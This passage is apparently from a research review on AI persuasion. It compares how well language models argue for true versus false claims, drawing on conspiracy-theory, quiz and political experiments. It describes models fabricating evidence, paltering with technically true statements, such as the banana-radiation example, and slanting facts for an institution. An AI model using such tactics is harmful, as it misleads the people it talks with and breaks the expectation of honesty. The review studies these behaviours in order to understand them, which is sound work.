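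Jones and colleagues plausibly suggest that people who dislike effort may not bother to counter a fluent and detailed argument. Their analysis adjusted for whether the AI was arguing for a true or false answer, but it estimated a single effect of enjoying thinking for both cases. It therefore doesn't show whether people who enjoy thinking are more discerning, which would mean resisting false arguments more than true ones.

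If people resisted true and false claims equally, the resistance could make them less accurate. Suppose a chatbot is right in 90 per cent of its disagreements with a user. If she followed it 3.9 points less often, she would avoid some errors but miss nine times as many corrections, and her accuracy in those disagreements would fall by about 3 points. The same resistance would help her only if the chatbot were wrong more often than she was.

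Two earlier results suggest that careful thinkers respond more to good evidence. In the 2024 debunking experiment, open-minded people changed their minds more. In the American election study, fact-checks worked better on people who enjoyed thinking, but falsehoods were no more effective on them than on others. The election result shows that these people were better at telling truth from falsehood, but the falsehoods in that study came with little argument. Nobody has yet shown the same pattern with an AI that argues equally well for both sides.

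Need for cognition may also be a proxy for general cognitive ability. The paper on adolescents cites research in which the trait had little or no consistent link with believing misinformation once researchers controlled for ability. Jones and colleagues did not report adjusting for ability, so their more resistant participants may just have been better at the puzzles.

### Prompts and warnings

If thinking helps, reminding people to do it might help too. Accuracy prompts do this by asking people to consider whether a headline is true, often just before they decide what to share online. In 2022, Pennycook and Rand combined 20 experiments on these prompts, with 26,863 participants in total. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by about 10 per cent compared with a control group and had little effect on true ones. The gain in discernment was in what people intended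 to share rather than in what they believed.

Accuracy prompts probably work because people on social media often aren't thinking about accuracy. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true is already thinking about it. Participants in the AI persuasion experiments rate the claim's truth before the conversation, which is close to an accuracy prompt, and false arguments still shift their beliefs. Jones and colleagues also told participants to think critically about the AI advisor's information, but most people who were unsure of their answer still switched to the AI's. The instruction may have helped a little, but every participant read it, so the study can't measure its effect.

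General warnings carry a different risk. They can make people more doubtful of true claims as well as false ones. Sultan and colleagues describe an analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who re-examined training that had seemed to help people spot misinformation. The training had made people more inclined to call everything false, but no better at telling true from false.

### Checking the answer elsewhere

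Unlike a warning, a verification tool can supply information about the particular claim. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested such a tool in 2026 with 477 people who thought they were trying a new AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question and received false information in reply. One answer claimed that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

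Liao and Sundar randomly varied how conversational the assistant was, and people found its false answers more credible when it was more so. They attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", their term for the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgment. A friendly style is thus another means of persuasion that works for false claims as well as true ones.

They also varied what came with the answer. Some people saw nothing extra, and some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking it was optional for some and required for others before they could continue. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half clicked it when it was optional.

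This is good evidence that people can use a checking tool against a false answer. It doesn't show that the tool improves discernment, because the assistant never gave a true answer. Checking may simply have made people suspicious of whatever they had read. Giving half the participants correct answers would settle this by showing whether people who check a true answer trust it no less than they otherwise would. People who choose to check may also differ from those who don't, so the group that had to click offers the fairer comparison.

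Help from an honest AI can make people's judgments more accurate, but they may not learn from it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real or fake, discussing them with an AI, and then judging new items alone. Their judgments improved by 21 per cent on average during the discussions, but by the fourth week their unassisted performance on new items had fallen by 15.3 per cent. With so few people, the size of the decline is uncertain, but there was no sign that the AI's good advice had made them better at spotting false news. People who come to rely on such a system would have little protection if it began to mislead them.

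Other designs make people do more of the thinking. Danry and colleagues describe research in which people choosing healthy food relied less on an AI when their access to its recommendations was limited, although they found the limits tiring. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers had an AI turn its explanation into a question, so that people had to work out whether a statement followed from its premises. These people identified flawed statements better than those who received ordinary explanations from an AI that was always right. This is a gain in discernment, but the flaws were logical ones. A question may prompt someone to notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, but they have to look outside the conversation to find out whether an AI has invented a statistic.

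## Does an AI need false statements to argue well for a false claim?

In most of the experiments where AI argued as well for falsehoods as for truths, it had permission to lie. Costello and colleagues withdrew that permission in the third of their four experiments on conspiracy theories, in which 818 participants talked with the standard version of GPT-4o. They gave the model a truth constraint, instructing it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion.

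The researchers checked whether GPT-4o obeyed by having another AI system, with access to web search, rate GPT-4o's factual claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Average accuracy: bunking | Average accuracy: debunking | False claims: bunking | False claims: debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, free to lie | 65.0 | 77.2 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
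| Standard, free to lie | 67.5 | 87.0 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, truth constraint | 85.6 | 89.9 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

A typical conversation contained about twelve claims specific enough to check. The constraint therefore cut the number of false claims in a bunking conversation from roughly three to fewer than one. If the remaining false claims were spread randomly across these conversations, about half of the conversations contained none.

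Bunking now raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 when the same model was allowed to lie. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, which is not reliably different from the earlier 12.9. The constraint probably had so little effect on debunking because most of the debunking AI's claims had already been accurate. Debunking now changed belief by 6.4 points more than bunking did, an advantage for truth far larger than chance could easily explain.

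Costello and colleagues label all the results of this experiment exploratory because they did not register it separately, although they chose the new instruction before collecting any data. Participants were randomly assigned to bunking or debunking, so the comparison between those two conditions is sound. Comparisons with the earlier experiment are weaker because its participants were different people, and those in this experiment were about eleven years younger on average.

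### Two reasons why bunking became weaker

GPT-4o did not argue for the theory as instructed in 15 per cent of the bunking conversations. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that the model had often begun presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in the conversations where the model did not comply, about as much as after ordinary debunking.

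When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its persuasive effect was between 7 and 8 points, 64 per cent of what it had been when the model was free to lie. Overall, the effect of bunking fell by 7.3 points. Roughly 3.9 of those points came from the conversations that turned against the theory, and roughly 3.5 came from weaker persuasion in the rest.

To measure the truth advantage among compliant conversations, the researchers kept only those debunking conversations in which GPT-4o would also have complied if asked to bunk. The model presumably failed to comply mostly when it could find little honest support for a theory, so dropping those conversations from the bunking group alone would have left the debunking group with more of the flimsiest theories, which may be the easiest to refute. With both groups restricted, debunking was 3.1 points more effective than bunking. The margin of error runs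 from 0.1 to 6.1 points, so the evidence for this smaller advantage barely rules out zero.

The 3.1 points apply to theories for which GPT-4o could find something true to say. Truth probably has its largest advantage on the theories that dropped out. Jones and colleagues similarly treat the truth advantage on their quiz questions as a lower bound when it is calculated without the conversations in which the AI gave up, because the AI may have given up when someone showed a good understanding of the question.

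### Misleading people with true statements

Even under the truth constraint, GPT-4o made people more confident in theories that were nearly all false. Some of the false claims it still made may have helped, but accurate conversations were persuasive too. Costello and colleagues found that in each of the two experiments where the AI was free to lie, the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points respectively, not far below the overall averages of 13.6 and 11.9. Under the truth constraint, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 5.1 points.

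These figures can't show what would happen if a given conversation were more accurate, because accuracy also depended on the theory. An AI that is free to lie has less need to when a theory has some real evidence behind it, as the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory does, so its most accurate conversations may have been about the most plausible theories. A conversation can also have high average accuracy and still depend on one false claim out of twelve.

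Costello and colleagues suggest that the constrained AI was paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. For example, an AI instructed to convince people that eating bananas exposes them to dangerous radiation could say that bananas contain potassium-40, which is radioactive, and that this kind of radiation can damage DNA. It could add that banana shipments have set off radiation alarms at ports, and that potassium-40 has a half-life of more than a billion years.

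These statements are all true, but the conclusion is false. The body keeps its potassium level steady by getting rid of any surplus, so eating bananas hardly changes how much potassium-40 a person carries. The long half-life, which sounds alarming, means that potassium-40 decays slowly and gives off little radiation at any one time.

A fact-checker who looked up the four statements one at a time would mark each of them true. The error is in the conclusion, which the AI doesn't have to state because the listener will draw it unaided. To catch the deception, a checker would have to ask what the statements imply together and what the AI left out. Costello and colleagues call the accuracy of each claim "local" truth and the accuracy of the overall conclusion "global" truth, and suspect that the two are only weakly related. Formal checking methods have the same difficulty. According to *SoK* (2026),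 a survey of such methods, a logically sound argument can still mislead because readers infer more than its premises support.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured how badly claim-by-claim checking can fail. They had a language model rewrite 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, keeping the same events but changing their order. In their illustration, a man is violent towards his partner, she leaves him, and she later goes out with someone else. If the outing comes first, she seems to have provoked the violence.

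They then tested whether automatic checkers, which also had the original text, gave the accurate summaries higher scores than the rearranged ones. On their measure, guessing scores 50 and a perfect checker scores 100. A checker that split each summary into single facts and verified them separately scored 50.5. The language model behind it scored 64.2 when it judged each summary as a whole, the best result of any existing checker they tried. These were fairly small models, and current ones would probably do better. But the banana argument would be harder to catch than a story told in the wrong order, which contradicts its source. The argument contradicts nothing, so a checker would need to know a fact that appears nowhere in it. In *RCMN* (2026), AI models could often tell how readers would interpret a misleading message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, particularly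 when it did so by omission.

### Slanting the facts without leaving any out

An AI may slant true information even if nobody asks it to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language models 160 invented scenarios, such as a bank customer considering a financial product. Each scenario included three facts for the decision and three against. The models summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with an aim, such as getting more people to sign up. The instructions stated the aim but not how to pursue it.

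The models rarely dropped unfavourable facts. Even the model whose selection changed most left out only about one extra unfavourable fact per eleven summaries. Instead, when they had an institution to serve, all twelve tended to put favourable facts earlier and describe the facts in more flattering terms. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". In the model whose ordering changed most, the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by 17 percentage points.

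The study did not test whether readers formed a false impression, and a reader who gets all six facts has some protection against one. The models also had only six facts to include. An AI arguing about a real event has far more to choose from, so nobody would notice most of its omissions.

### False answers to quiz questions

When AI systems argued for wrong answers to quiz questions, they very rarely paltered (misled with technically true statements) without also making false statements. Jones and colleagues had an AI system label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations from their four experiments. Language models made false statements in 94 per cent of the conversations where they argued for a false answer, and in 7 per cent of those where they argued for a true one. They paltered in 68 per cent of the conversations where they argued for a false answer, and in 5 per cent of the others. Only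 51 of the 3,563 conversations, which included some with human persuaders, contained paltering but no false statement.

The AI was allowed to lie, so this doesn't prove that it needed to. Still, misleading people using only true statements is probably harder on questions that a short explanation can settle. To argue that a full bathtub overflows when the ice in it melts, an AI could truthfully say that some of the ice is above the waterline and will become water. But if the listener asked how much water the ice already displaces, an honest answer would show that the claim is false. Someone arguing for a conspiracy theory seldom faces such a decisive question.

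When the AI made misleading statements, its odds of winning over someone who disagreed were about 50 per cent higher, after allowing for the person's confidence and whether the AI's answer was true. Outright false statements had no reliable link with success, but nearly every argument for a false answer contained some, so there were few without them to compare. The link between misleading statements and success is also uncertain, because nobody assigned the tactics at random and the two researchers who labelled a sample by hand agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other tactic. If people looking for misleading statements have trouble agreeing on them, someone in the middle of a conversation has little chance of spotting them.

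### Why the most persuasive AIs were also less accurate

The British political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues seem at first to show that false statements make an AI more persuasive. The researchers estimated which combinations of model, training and instructions would persuade best. In conversations using those combinations, 29.7 per cent of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 per cent on average. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, but it also made the AI less accurate. With that instruction, 62 per cent of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

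However, when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it did not become more persuasive. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, while its effect on opinions was 0.7 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the versions they tested, those that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims.

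Both findings make sense if people are persuaded by the amount of apparent evidence, whether or not it is accurate, and if making more claims leads to more errors. The most persuasive conversations contained 22.1 factual claims on average, compared with 5.6 in a typical one. That works out at roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. An AI that makes 22 claims about rail fares in a few minutes will soon use up the well-documented facts and move on to claims it is more likely to get wrong.

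Models can also become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained some models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people well. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasiveness about the same.

The newer models in the fourth conspiracy experiment, which were all free to invent evidence, fit this pattern too. When they argued for the theory, 41 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false, compared with 82 per cent for Grok 4 and 89 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Yet Claude raised belief the most. (With only three models, which also differed in other ways, this is weak evidence.)

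The fabrication test was also weak, because the instruction barely changed the model's behaviour. It raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. In conversations with ten claims each, that is one more inaccurate claim in every four conversations, which is too small a change to expect a large effect.

Arguing for a political position may also require fewer falsehoods than arguing for a false factual claim. There is plenty of true evidence both for and against higher defence spending, so an advocate for either side rarely runs out of facts. There is much less true evidence that NASA staged the moon landings. This could explain why the truth constraint weakened bunking even when the AI complied. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell only from 12.6 to 12.0, so if only the amount of evidence mattered, the effect should have stayed nearly the same. The invented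 claims were apparently more persuasive than the true ones that replaced them.

Alternatively, the instruction may have changed the AI's tone. GPT-4o had to aim for logical as well as factual accuracy, and may have added qualifications such as "this doesn't prove a cover-up". To separate the two explanations, researchers could have an AI write confident arguments and then replace only the false claims with true ones.

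### How far to trust the accuracy scores

AI systems did nearly all the fact-checking in these experiments because there were hundreds of thousands of claims, too many for people to check. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their AI checker with two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages, and the ratings correlated closely, at 0.84. But the researchers had picked messages that ranged evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which tends to raise a correlation. A high correlation also shows only that the AI ranked the messages much as people did, so it could still be too strict or too lenient overall.

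In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including the same checker (a version of GPT-4o with web search), on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact. The models had to choose the verdict that PolitiFact's journalists had given each claim on a six-step scale. Standard models did poorly, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. Models did far better when given summaries of those articles, which is unsurprising because the summaries included the verdict.

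Picking one of six verdicts on a disputed political claim is harder than deciding whether an ordinary claim is more accurate than not, so this doesn't discredit the accuracy scores. It does suggest that the differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact percentages. Even the differences could be somewhat off, because an AI that makes 22 claims will probably include more that are obscure, and a checker that finds no source for a true but obscure claim may rate it as inaccurate. In the conspiracy experiments, the scored claims also included direct statements of the theory, which count as false whenever the theory is false. The bunking AI would therefore have scored lower than the debunking AI even if all its supporting evidence had been genuine.

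### What argument adds and what the rule adds

Anyone who sets up a chatbot to deceive people can leave out the truth constraint. Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, not as protection against determined misuse. Developers or governments could try to impose a similar rule on everyone, but somebody would have to decide what counts as true. *Truthful AI* (2021) warns that every method of deciding this will make mistakes, and that a fixed arbiter of truth could become a tool of propaganda or censorship. It therefore favours rules that aim only to prevent egregious untruths. Such a rule would forbid an AI from inventing a confession by one of the conspirators, but it would allow the argument about bananas.

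The constraint also depends on which claims the model treats as true. This made little difference in the experiment, because nearly all the theories were false and GPT-4o could usually identify accurate claims. If a real conspiracy were still secret and most published sources denied it, the constraint could weaken the argument that the conspiracy existed.

About half of the 6.4-point truth advantage came from conversations where the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed. This part comes from the rule and the model's response to it, and would exist even if listeners were no better at resisting false arguments than true ones.

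The other half, about 3 points, comes from argument. Both sides made mostly accurate claims, and the case for the truth moved people further, as you would expect if the true side has more and better real evidence to choose from. But this advantage appeared only when a rule stopped the false side from making up evidence. It was also small, because selecting true facts still moved people 7 or 8 points towards a claim that was usually false.

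## Do true beliefs last longer and spread further than false ones?

Most of the comparisons so far measure the average change in belief right after a conversation. Two groups with the same average can still differ in how many people changed their minds completely, how easily someone could reverse the change, what they tell others and what they believe a month later. In some of these respects, Costello and colleagues found signs of a truth advantage that the averages did not show.

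### Large changes of mind

In their first experiment, debunking shifted 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent for bunking. That is roughly 90 people against 40, in groups of about 550. Bunking made up for this by producing a larger number of modest shifts.

A made-up example shows how the averages can still be similar. Suppose debunking moves 16 people in 100 by 50 points and the other 84 by 5, an average of 12.2. Bunking moves 7 people by 50 points and the other 93 by 11, an average of 13.7. Both averages are very close to the real ones. The real margins of error also suggest that responses to debunking varied more, with a standard deviation of about 24 points compared with 17 for bunking.

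Costello and colleagues interpret this to mean that bunking convinced many people their theory might have some merit, while debunking convinced a smaller number to abandon it. That could happen if the true side sometimes has a decisive fact. For example, learning about the rod in the Apollo flag might persuade someone whose suspicions came from the flag to abandon the theory, but have little effect on anyone else.

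But the belief scale may explain part of the difference. Participants started at 55 on average, so a 40-point fall took a typical person to 15 and a 40-point rise took them to 95. By Bayes' rule, the fall requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7, and the rise requires about 16. Evidence just strong enough to lower someone from 55 to 15 would, if it pointed the other way, raise them only to 89, and that 34-point rise would not count as a large change. Equally strong arguments would therefore produce more large falls than large rises.

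The researchers also did not plan this analysis in advance, and they could have chosen a threshold other than 40 points. However, a test comparing the whole distributions also found a difference (p = 0.001), and the pattern appeared again in their later experiments. The difference is probably real, but it may not mean that the true side had stronger arguments.

### Undoing a false conversation

In the first experiment, the debriefing after each bunking conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, leaving people 3.2 points below where they had started.

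The false conversation may still have had some effect, even though belief ended below its starting point. Debunking alone had lowered belief by 12 to 13 points, so people who heard the false case and then the corrections were still 6 to 10 points more inclined to believe the theory than people who heard only the debunking. This comparison is rough, because the correcting AI only had to rebut false statements, whereas the debunking AI could make the best case it could find.

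Before the correction, a written notice also warned participants that the first AI might have made things up, which seldom happens outside a laboratory. Someone who then disregarded everything the first AI had told her would return to her original belief before hearing any rebuttal. In the first experiment, returning to original beliefs could alone explain 13.6 of the 19.2 points. Participants gave their next rating only after both the notice and the conversation, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

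In the fourth experiment, people in the debunking group also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of debunking persisted afterwards. An honest AI that speaks last can therefore undo false persuasion without undoing true persuasion. This is an advantage for truth, but it depends on the second AI being honest. The result doesn't show that true beliefs can withstand an attack, because an AI looking for false statements would have found much less to dispute in a debunking conversation.

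A dishonest AI could imitate this procedure by telling someone who had just been through a debunking conversation that the first AI had lied, then "correcting" each accurate statement. Costello and colleagues did not test this. Danry and colleagues' headline experiment suggests it might work to some extent, since GPT-3 considerably lowered belief in true headlines just by labelling them false.

Honest help from an AI does not necessarily prepare people for such an attack either. In the month-long experiment in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, people's unaided accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points a week on items they judged just after using the AI, compared with 3.5 on items they judged before using it. The researchers suggest that people had come to depend on the AI or were tired.

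A direct test would have each person talk to one AI that argues for the truth and another that argues for a false version of the same claim, in random order, and then debrief everyone honestly. If people mostly believe whoever spoke last, those who heard the true side last would end up closer to the truth than they started, and the others would end up further away. If both groups moved towards the truth, the true side would have an advantage that persists even when it is contradicted. The experiment should also vary whether the second AI accuses the first of lying, because that accusation may matter more than any of the facts.

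### What people would post

True and false persuasion differed most in what people were willing to tell others. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share each post publicly. Nobody published the posts, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

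Five language models then scored how strongly each post supported or opposed the theory. They were not told which conversation the writer had had. One of the researchers also scored 150 posts by hand, and the models' scores fell on the same side as the researcher's in 87 per cent of cases. The table shows the change in the share of people who would probably post for or against the theory, meaning that they rated their likelihood of sharing above 50.

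| Conversation | Would post for the theory | Would post against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking, all four models | −23.9 points | +22.2 points |
| Bunking, Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Bunking, Grok 4 | +8.5 points | no clear change |
| Bunking, Gemini 3 Pro | +4.1 points | no clear change |
| Bunking, GPT-5.2 | −20.8 points | increase |

None of the three increases in posts for the theory was clearly larger than chance would produce, although Claude's and Grok's came close. Yet Claude had raised private belief by 23 points, more than it lowered belief when debunking. Across the conversations where the AI argued as instructed, debunking changed what people would post about three times as much as bunking did. (Among all participants the ratio was 28 to 1, but that is mostly because GPT-5.2 rarely argued for the theory.)

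This gap was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the AI's side, so changes in private belief don't explain it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Someone who now thinks a theory is 70 per cent likely may still not want to defend it in public, and good arguments against a theory may lead someone to keep quiet about it even if she still half believes it.

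If this explanation is right, claims may have the advantage because they are respectable, not because they are true. Supporting a conspiracy theory in public is usually riskier than opposing it, but in a community where most people believe the theory, the same caution could keep people from posting the truth. Repeating the experiment with real conspiracies that still sound far-fetched, such as the CIA's mind-control research, would help show whether the advantage comes from truth or respectability.

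Bunking may also have had little room to reduce posts against the theory, because participants had chosen one they found partly believable and few may have wanted to criticise it publicly anyway. That would not explain why bunking did so little to increase posts supporting the theory.

Costello and colleagues conclude that debunking might have an advantage online even if bots on both sides were equally persuasive. This is plausible for posts by undecided people. But the experiment excluded committed believers, who may produce much of the content that spreads a theory. A bot that can persuade people in conversation can also write its own posts.

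### How long persuasion lasts

The effect of debunking hardly faded over two months in the 2024 study, but it is much harder to study how long false persuasion lasts. Researchers corrected the false beliefs produced in the bunking experiments, so they could not measure how long those beliefs would have lasted uncorrected. Other studies end too early. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which examines manipulative conversations with AI, measured beliefs only straight afterwards and left their durability to future research.

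Experiments on political opinions are the nearest substitute, because researchers can leave participants with a new opinion without leaving them convinced of a false conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants in their 2025 experiments again a month later. In their 2026 study comparing AI with debaters and other skilled persuaders, they followed up with 2,782 people after five to ten months, usually about ten. The table shows each effect relative to a control group.

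| Persuader | Delay | Immediate effect (points) | Later effect (points) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conversation on one of ten issues | 1 month | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| GPT-4o, conversation on a wider set of issues | 1 month | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| GPT-4o, single written message | 1 month | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Several newer AI models, conversation | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
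| Human persuaders, conversation | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

A conversation with GPT-4o was almost 3 points more persuasive than a 200-word message at first, but only about 0.2 points more a month later. After five to ten months, the newer models' effect was small but still detectable, but the human persuaders' effect could have been zero.

The effect on behaviour was harder to detect later. In another part of the 2026 study, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

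Two other studies found effects that outlasted the conversation. Scientific American reported that many participants in the experiment on Harris and Trump still felt the chatbots' influence a month later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot tried to shift the moral judgments of about 50 people. Compared with a neutral conversation, it changed their ratings by about 11 per cent at first and 13 per cent after two weeks. The two-week result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), so it is weak evidence that the effect did not fade.

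Comparing these results with the 2024 debunking study does not show that true beliefs last longer, because political opinions are not false beliefs. People also hear arguments about taxes and immigration every week, whereas someone who has stopped believing a theory about the Kennedy assassination may not hear it mentioned for months. Durability varies even among conspiracy theories, and about half of the effect on antisemitic theories had gone after five or six weeks.

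True beliefs might last longer than false ones, but that depends on what happens after the conversation. People seem to notice very little inaccuracy during the conversation itself. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False beliefs might still fade faster if people later look things up or run into facts that don't fit. But someone whose friends all believe a false theory will mostly hear it confirmed, so that belief might last longer.

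Psychologists have also found that attitudes tend to last longer when people have examined the arguments carefully. This would favour truth if only true claims survived careful examination. Hackenburg and colleagues thought that AI's long, rapid messages might leave people less time to examine its claims. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders. The AI's effects did not fade faster, although the human effects had become so small that the comparison is imprecise.

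These political data might allow a first test of whether accuracy affects durability. The researchers fact-checked many of the conversations and later questioned many of the participants again. If the effect of inaccurate evidence fades faster, people who heard more of it should have kept a smaller share of their change in opinion. But the researchers didn't randomly assign accuracy, so the issue discussed or the model used might explain any difference.

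### A fair test of durability

A better experiment would use harmless questions with known answers, such as the one about ice melting in a full bathtub. Being wrong about this for two weeks hurts nobody, while being wrong about a vaccine could. Participants would agree beforehand that they might receive false information and that the researchers would correct it only at the end of the study.

The researchers would choose questions that about half of people get right, then randomly assign the same AI to argue for the true or the false answer. A third group would talk about something else. Everyone would give a rating before the conversation, straight after it and two weeks later, and would then learn the right answer. Anyone who didn't return would get the answer by message, so that dropping out left no one misinformed.

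The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose arguments for true and false answers both move people 12 points at first, and after two weeks 9 points of that shift remain for true answers and 6 for false ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, the study would need about 700 people in each of the two persuasion groups to return after two weeks, if individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points.

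Researchers could also ask a random half of each group to look up the answer during the two weeks. If false beliefs faded faster than true ones only in that half, checking would explain the difference. If they faded faster in both halves, people might be remembering true explanations better, or working out for themselves what was wrong with the false ones.

People care little about bathtubs, so the results might not apply to conspiracy theories. To test this, researchers could contact participants again a month after a bunking conversation and its correction, and compare them with people who never heard the AI's false case. If belief had risen again in the first group, the correction would have worn off faster than the falsehood. Every participant would have been corrected before leaving the original session, but the study could not show how long the false belief would have lasted without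 a correction.

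## Does truth gain from AI systems' reluctance to argue for falsehoods?

Even if people were as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth, truth would gain if AI systems agreed to argue for it more often than for falsehoods, because an argument can change people's minds only if somebody makes it.

Suppose an AI moves people 12 points in whichever direction it argues, roughly as GPT-4o did. Suppose also that it argues for every true claim it is asked to defend, but for only one in five false ones. On average, a request to defend a true claim then moves a listener 12 points towards the truth, and a request to defend a false one moves a listener 2.4 points towards the falsehood. The 9.6-point gap comes entirely from the AI's refusals, because the false arguments would have been just as persuasive if listeners had heard them. The developer could change how often the AI refuses in the next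 version.

### How often models agree to promote a conspiracy theory

In the bunking experiments, Costello and colleagues measured willingness separately from persuasion by automatically checking whether the model's first reply argued for its assigned side. The method behind this check agrees with human coders 84 per cent of the time, about as often as human coders agree with each other.

| Model | Tried to argue for the theory when instructed to |
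|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% |
| Standard GPT-4o, truth constraint | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% |

One added instruction to stay accurate made more difference to GPT-4o's willingness than all its usual safeguards.

GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to argue for the theory, it argued against it in 62.5 per cent of conversations and openly declined in another 15.6 per cent. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims in the bunking group were false, although its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

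Arguing against a false claim does more for truth than declining to argue for it, which leaves the listener's belief roughly unchanged. In GPT-5.2's bunking group, belief fell by an average of 14 points. If only the conversations in which it argued against the theory changed anyone's mind, those conversations must have lowered belief by about 22 points on average. The other three new models lowered belief by a similar amount, 17 to 25 points, when debunking. GPT-5.2's occasional attempts to promote a theory therefore probably had little effect, unless it was an unusually strong debunker.

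All four newer models were among the most advanced of their time, so greater capability does not by itself make a model reluctant. Costello and colleagues conclude that developers have to build in reluctance deliberately. The rates may be a poor guide to today's chatbots, because each model received only one set of bunking instructions, about one kind of claim, and all four have since had successors.

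### Falsehoods that are hard to keep up

A model that agrees to argue for a falsehood may still abandon it partway through. In the quiz experiments of Jones and colleagues, language models explicitly gave up their assigned position in 8.0 per cent of the conversations where they argued for a false answer, but in just one of the 1,467 conversations where they argued for a true one.

Nearly half of these concessions came from one question: if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, on which day is it half as big as it will be on day 10? The answer is the day before, day 9. Models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54 per cent of the time. A starter that reached half its final size on day 5 would reach its full size on day 6 and be sixteen times too big by day 10, so working through the doubling reveals the contradiction. Eleven of the 30 questions produced no concessions.

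This resembles Aristotle's view that true things are easier to prove, except that here the difficulty affects the speaker before the listener. Resistance from the listener did matter. Models arguing for a false answer gave up more often with people who had initially disagreed (11.0 per cent of conversations) than with people who had agreed (2.6 per cent). But about a fifth of all concessions came in the model's first message, and in 14 of 119 cases the model corrected someone who already accepted its assigned answer.

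The AI rarely conceded in these experiments, so concessions contributed only modestly to the truth advantage. Across the 677 conversations that Jones and colleagues pooled, the AI's odds of success were about 1.7 times as high for true answers as for false ones. Without the 12 conversations in which it conceded, the ratio was about 1.5.

GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, never gave up in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the questions that caused the most concessions, including the sourdough one, but this explains only part of the difference from the older GPT-4.5. On the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had given up in 4.6 per cent of conversations where it argued for a false answer. GPT-5 was assigned a false answer in roughly 225 conversations, so at the same rate it would have given up about ten times. GPT-5 also made misleading statements in 84 per cent of its arguments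 for false answers, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-4.5.

More capable models may be better at following instructions, including instructions to defend false claims. If so, truth will gain less and less from models arguing poorly for those claims. GPT-5.2, from the same developer as GPT-5, behaved in almost the opposite way, although the task and instructions were also different. GPT-5.2's reluctance seems to result from training rather than from difficulty finding arguments.

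### What chatbots do when nobody assigns them a side

Most people who ask a chatbot about a rumour do not tell it which side to take. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of this situation. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025.

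The testers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions, in English, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with access to the web.

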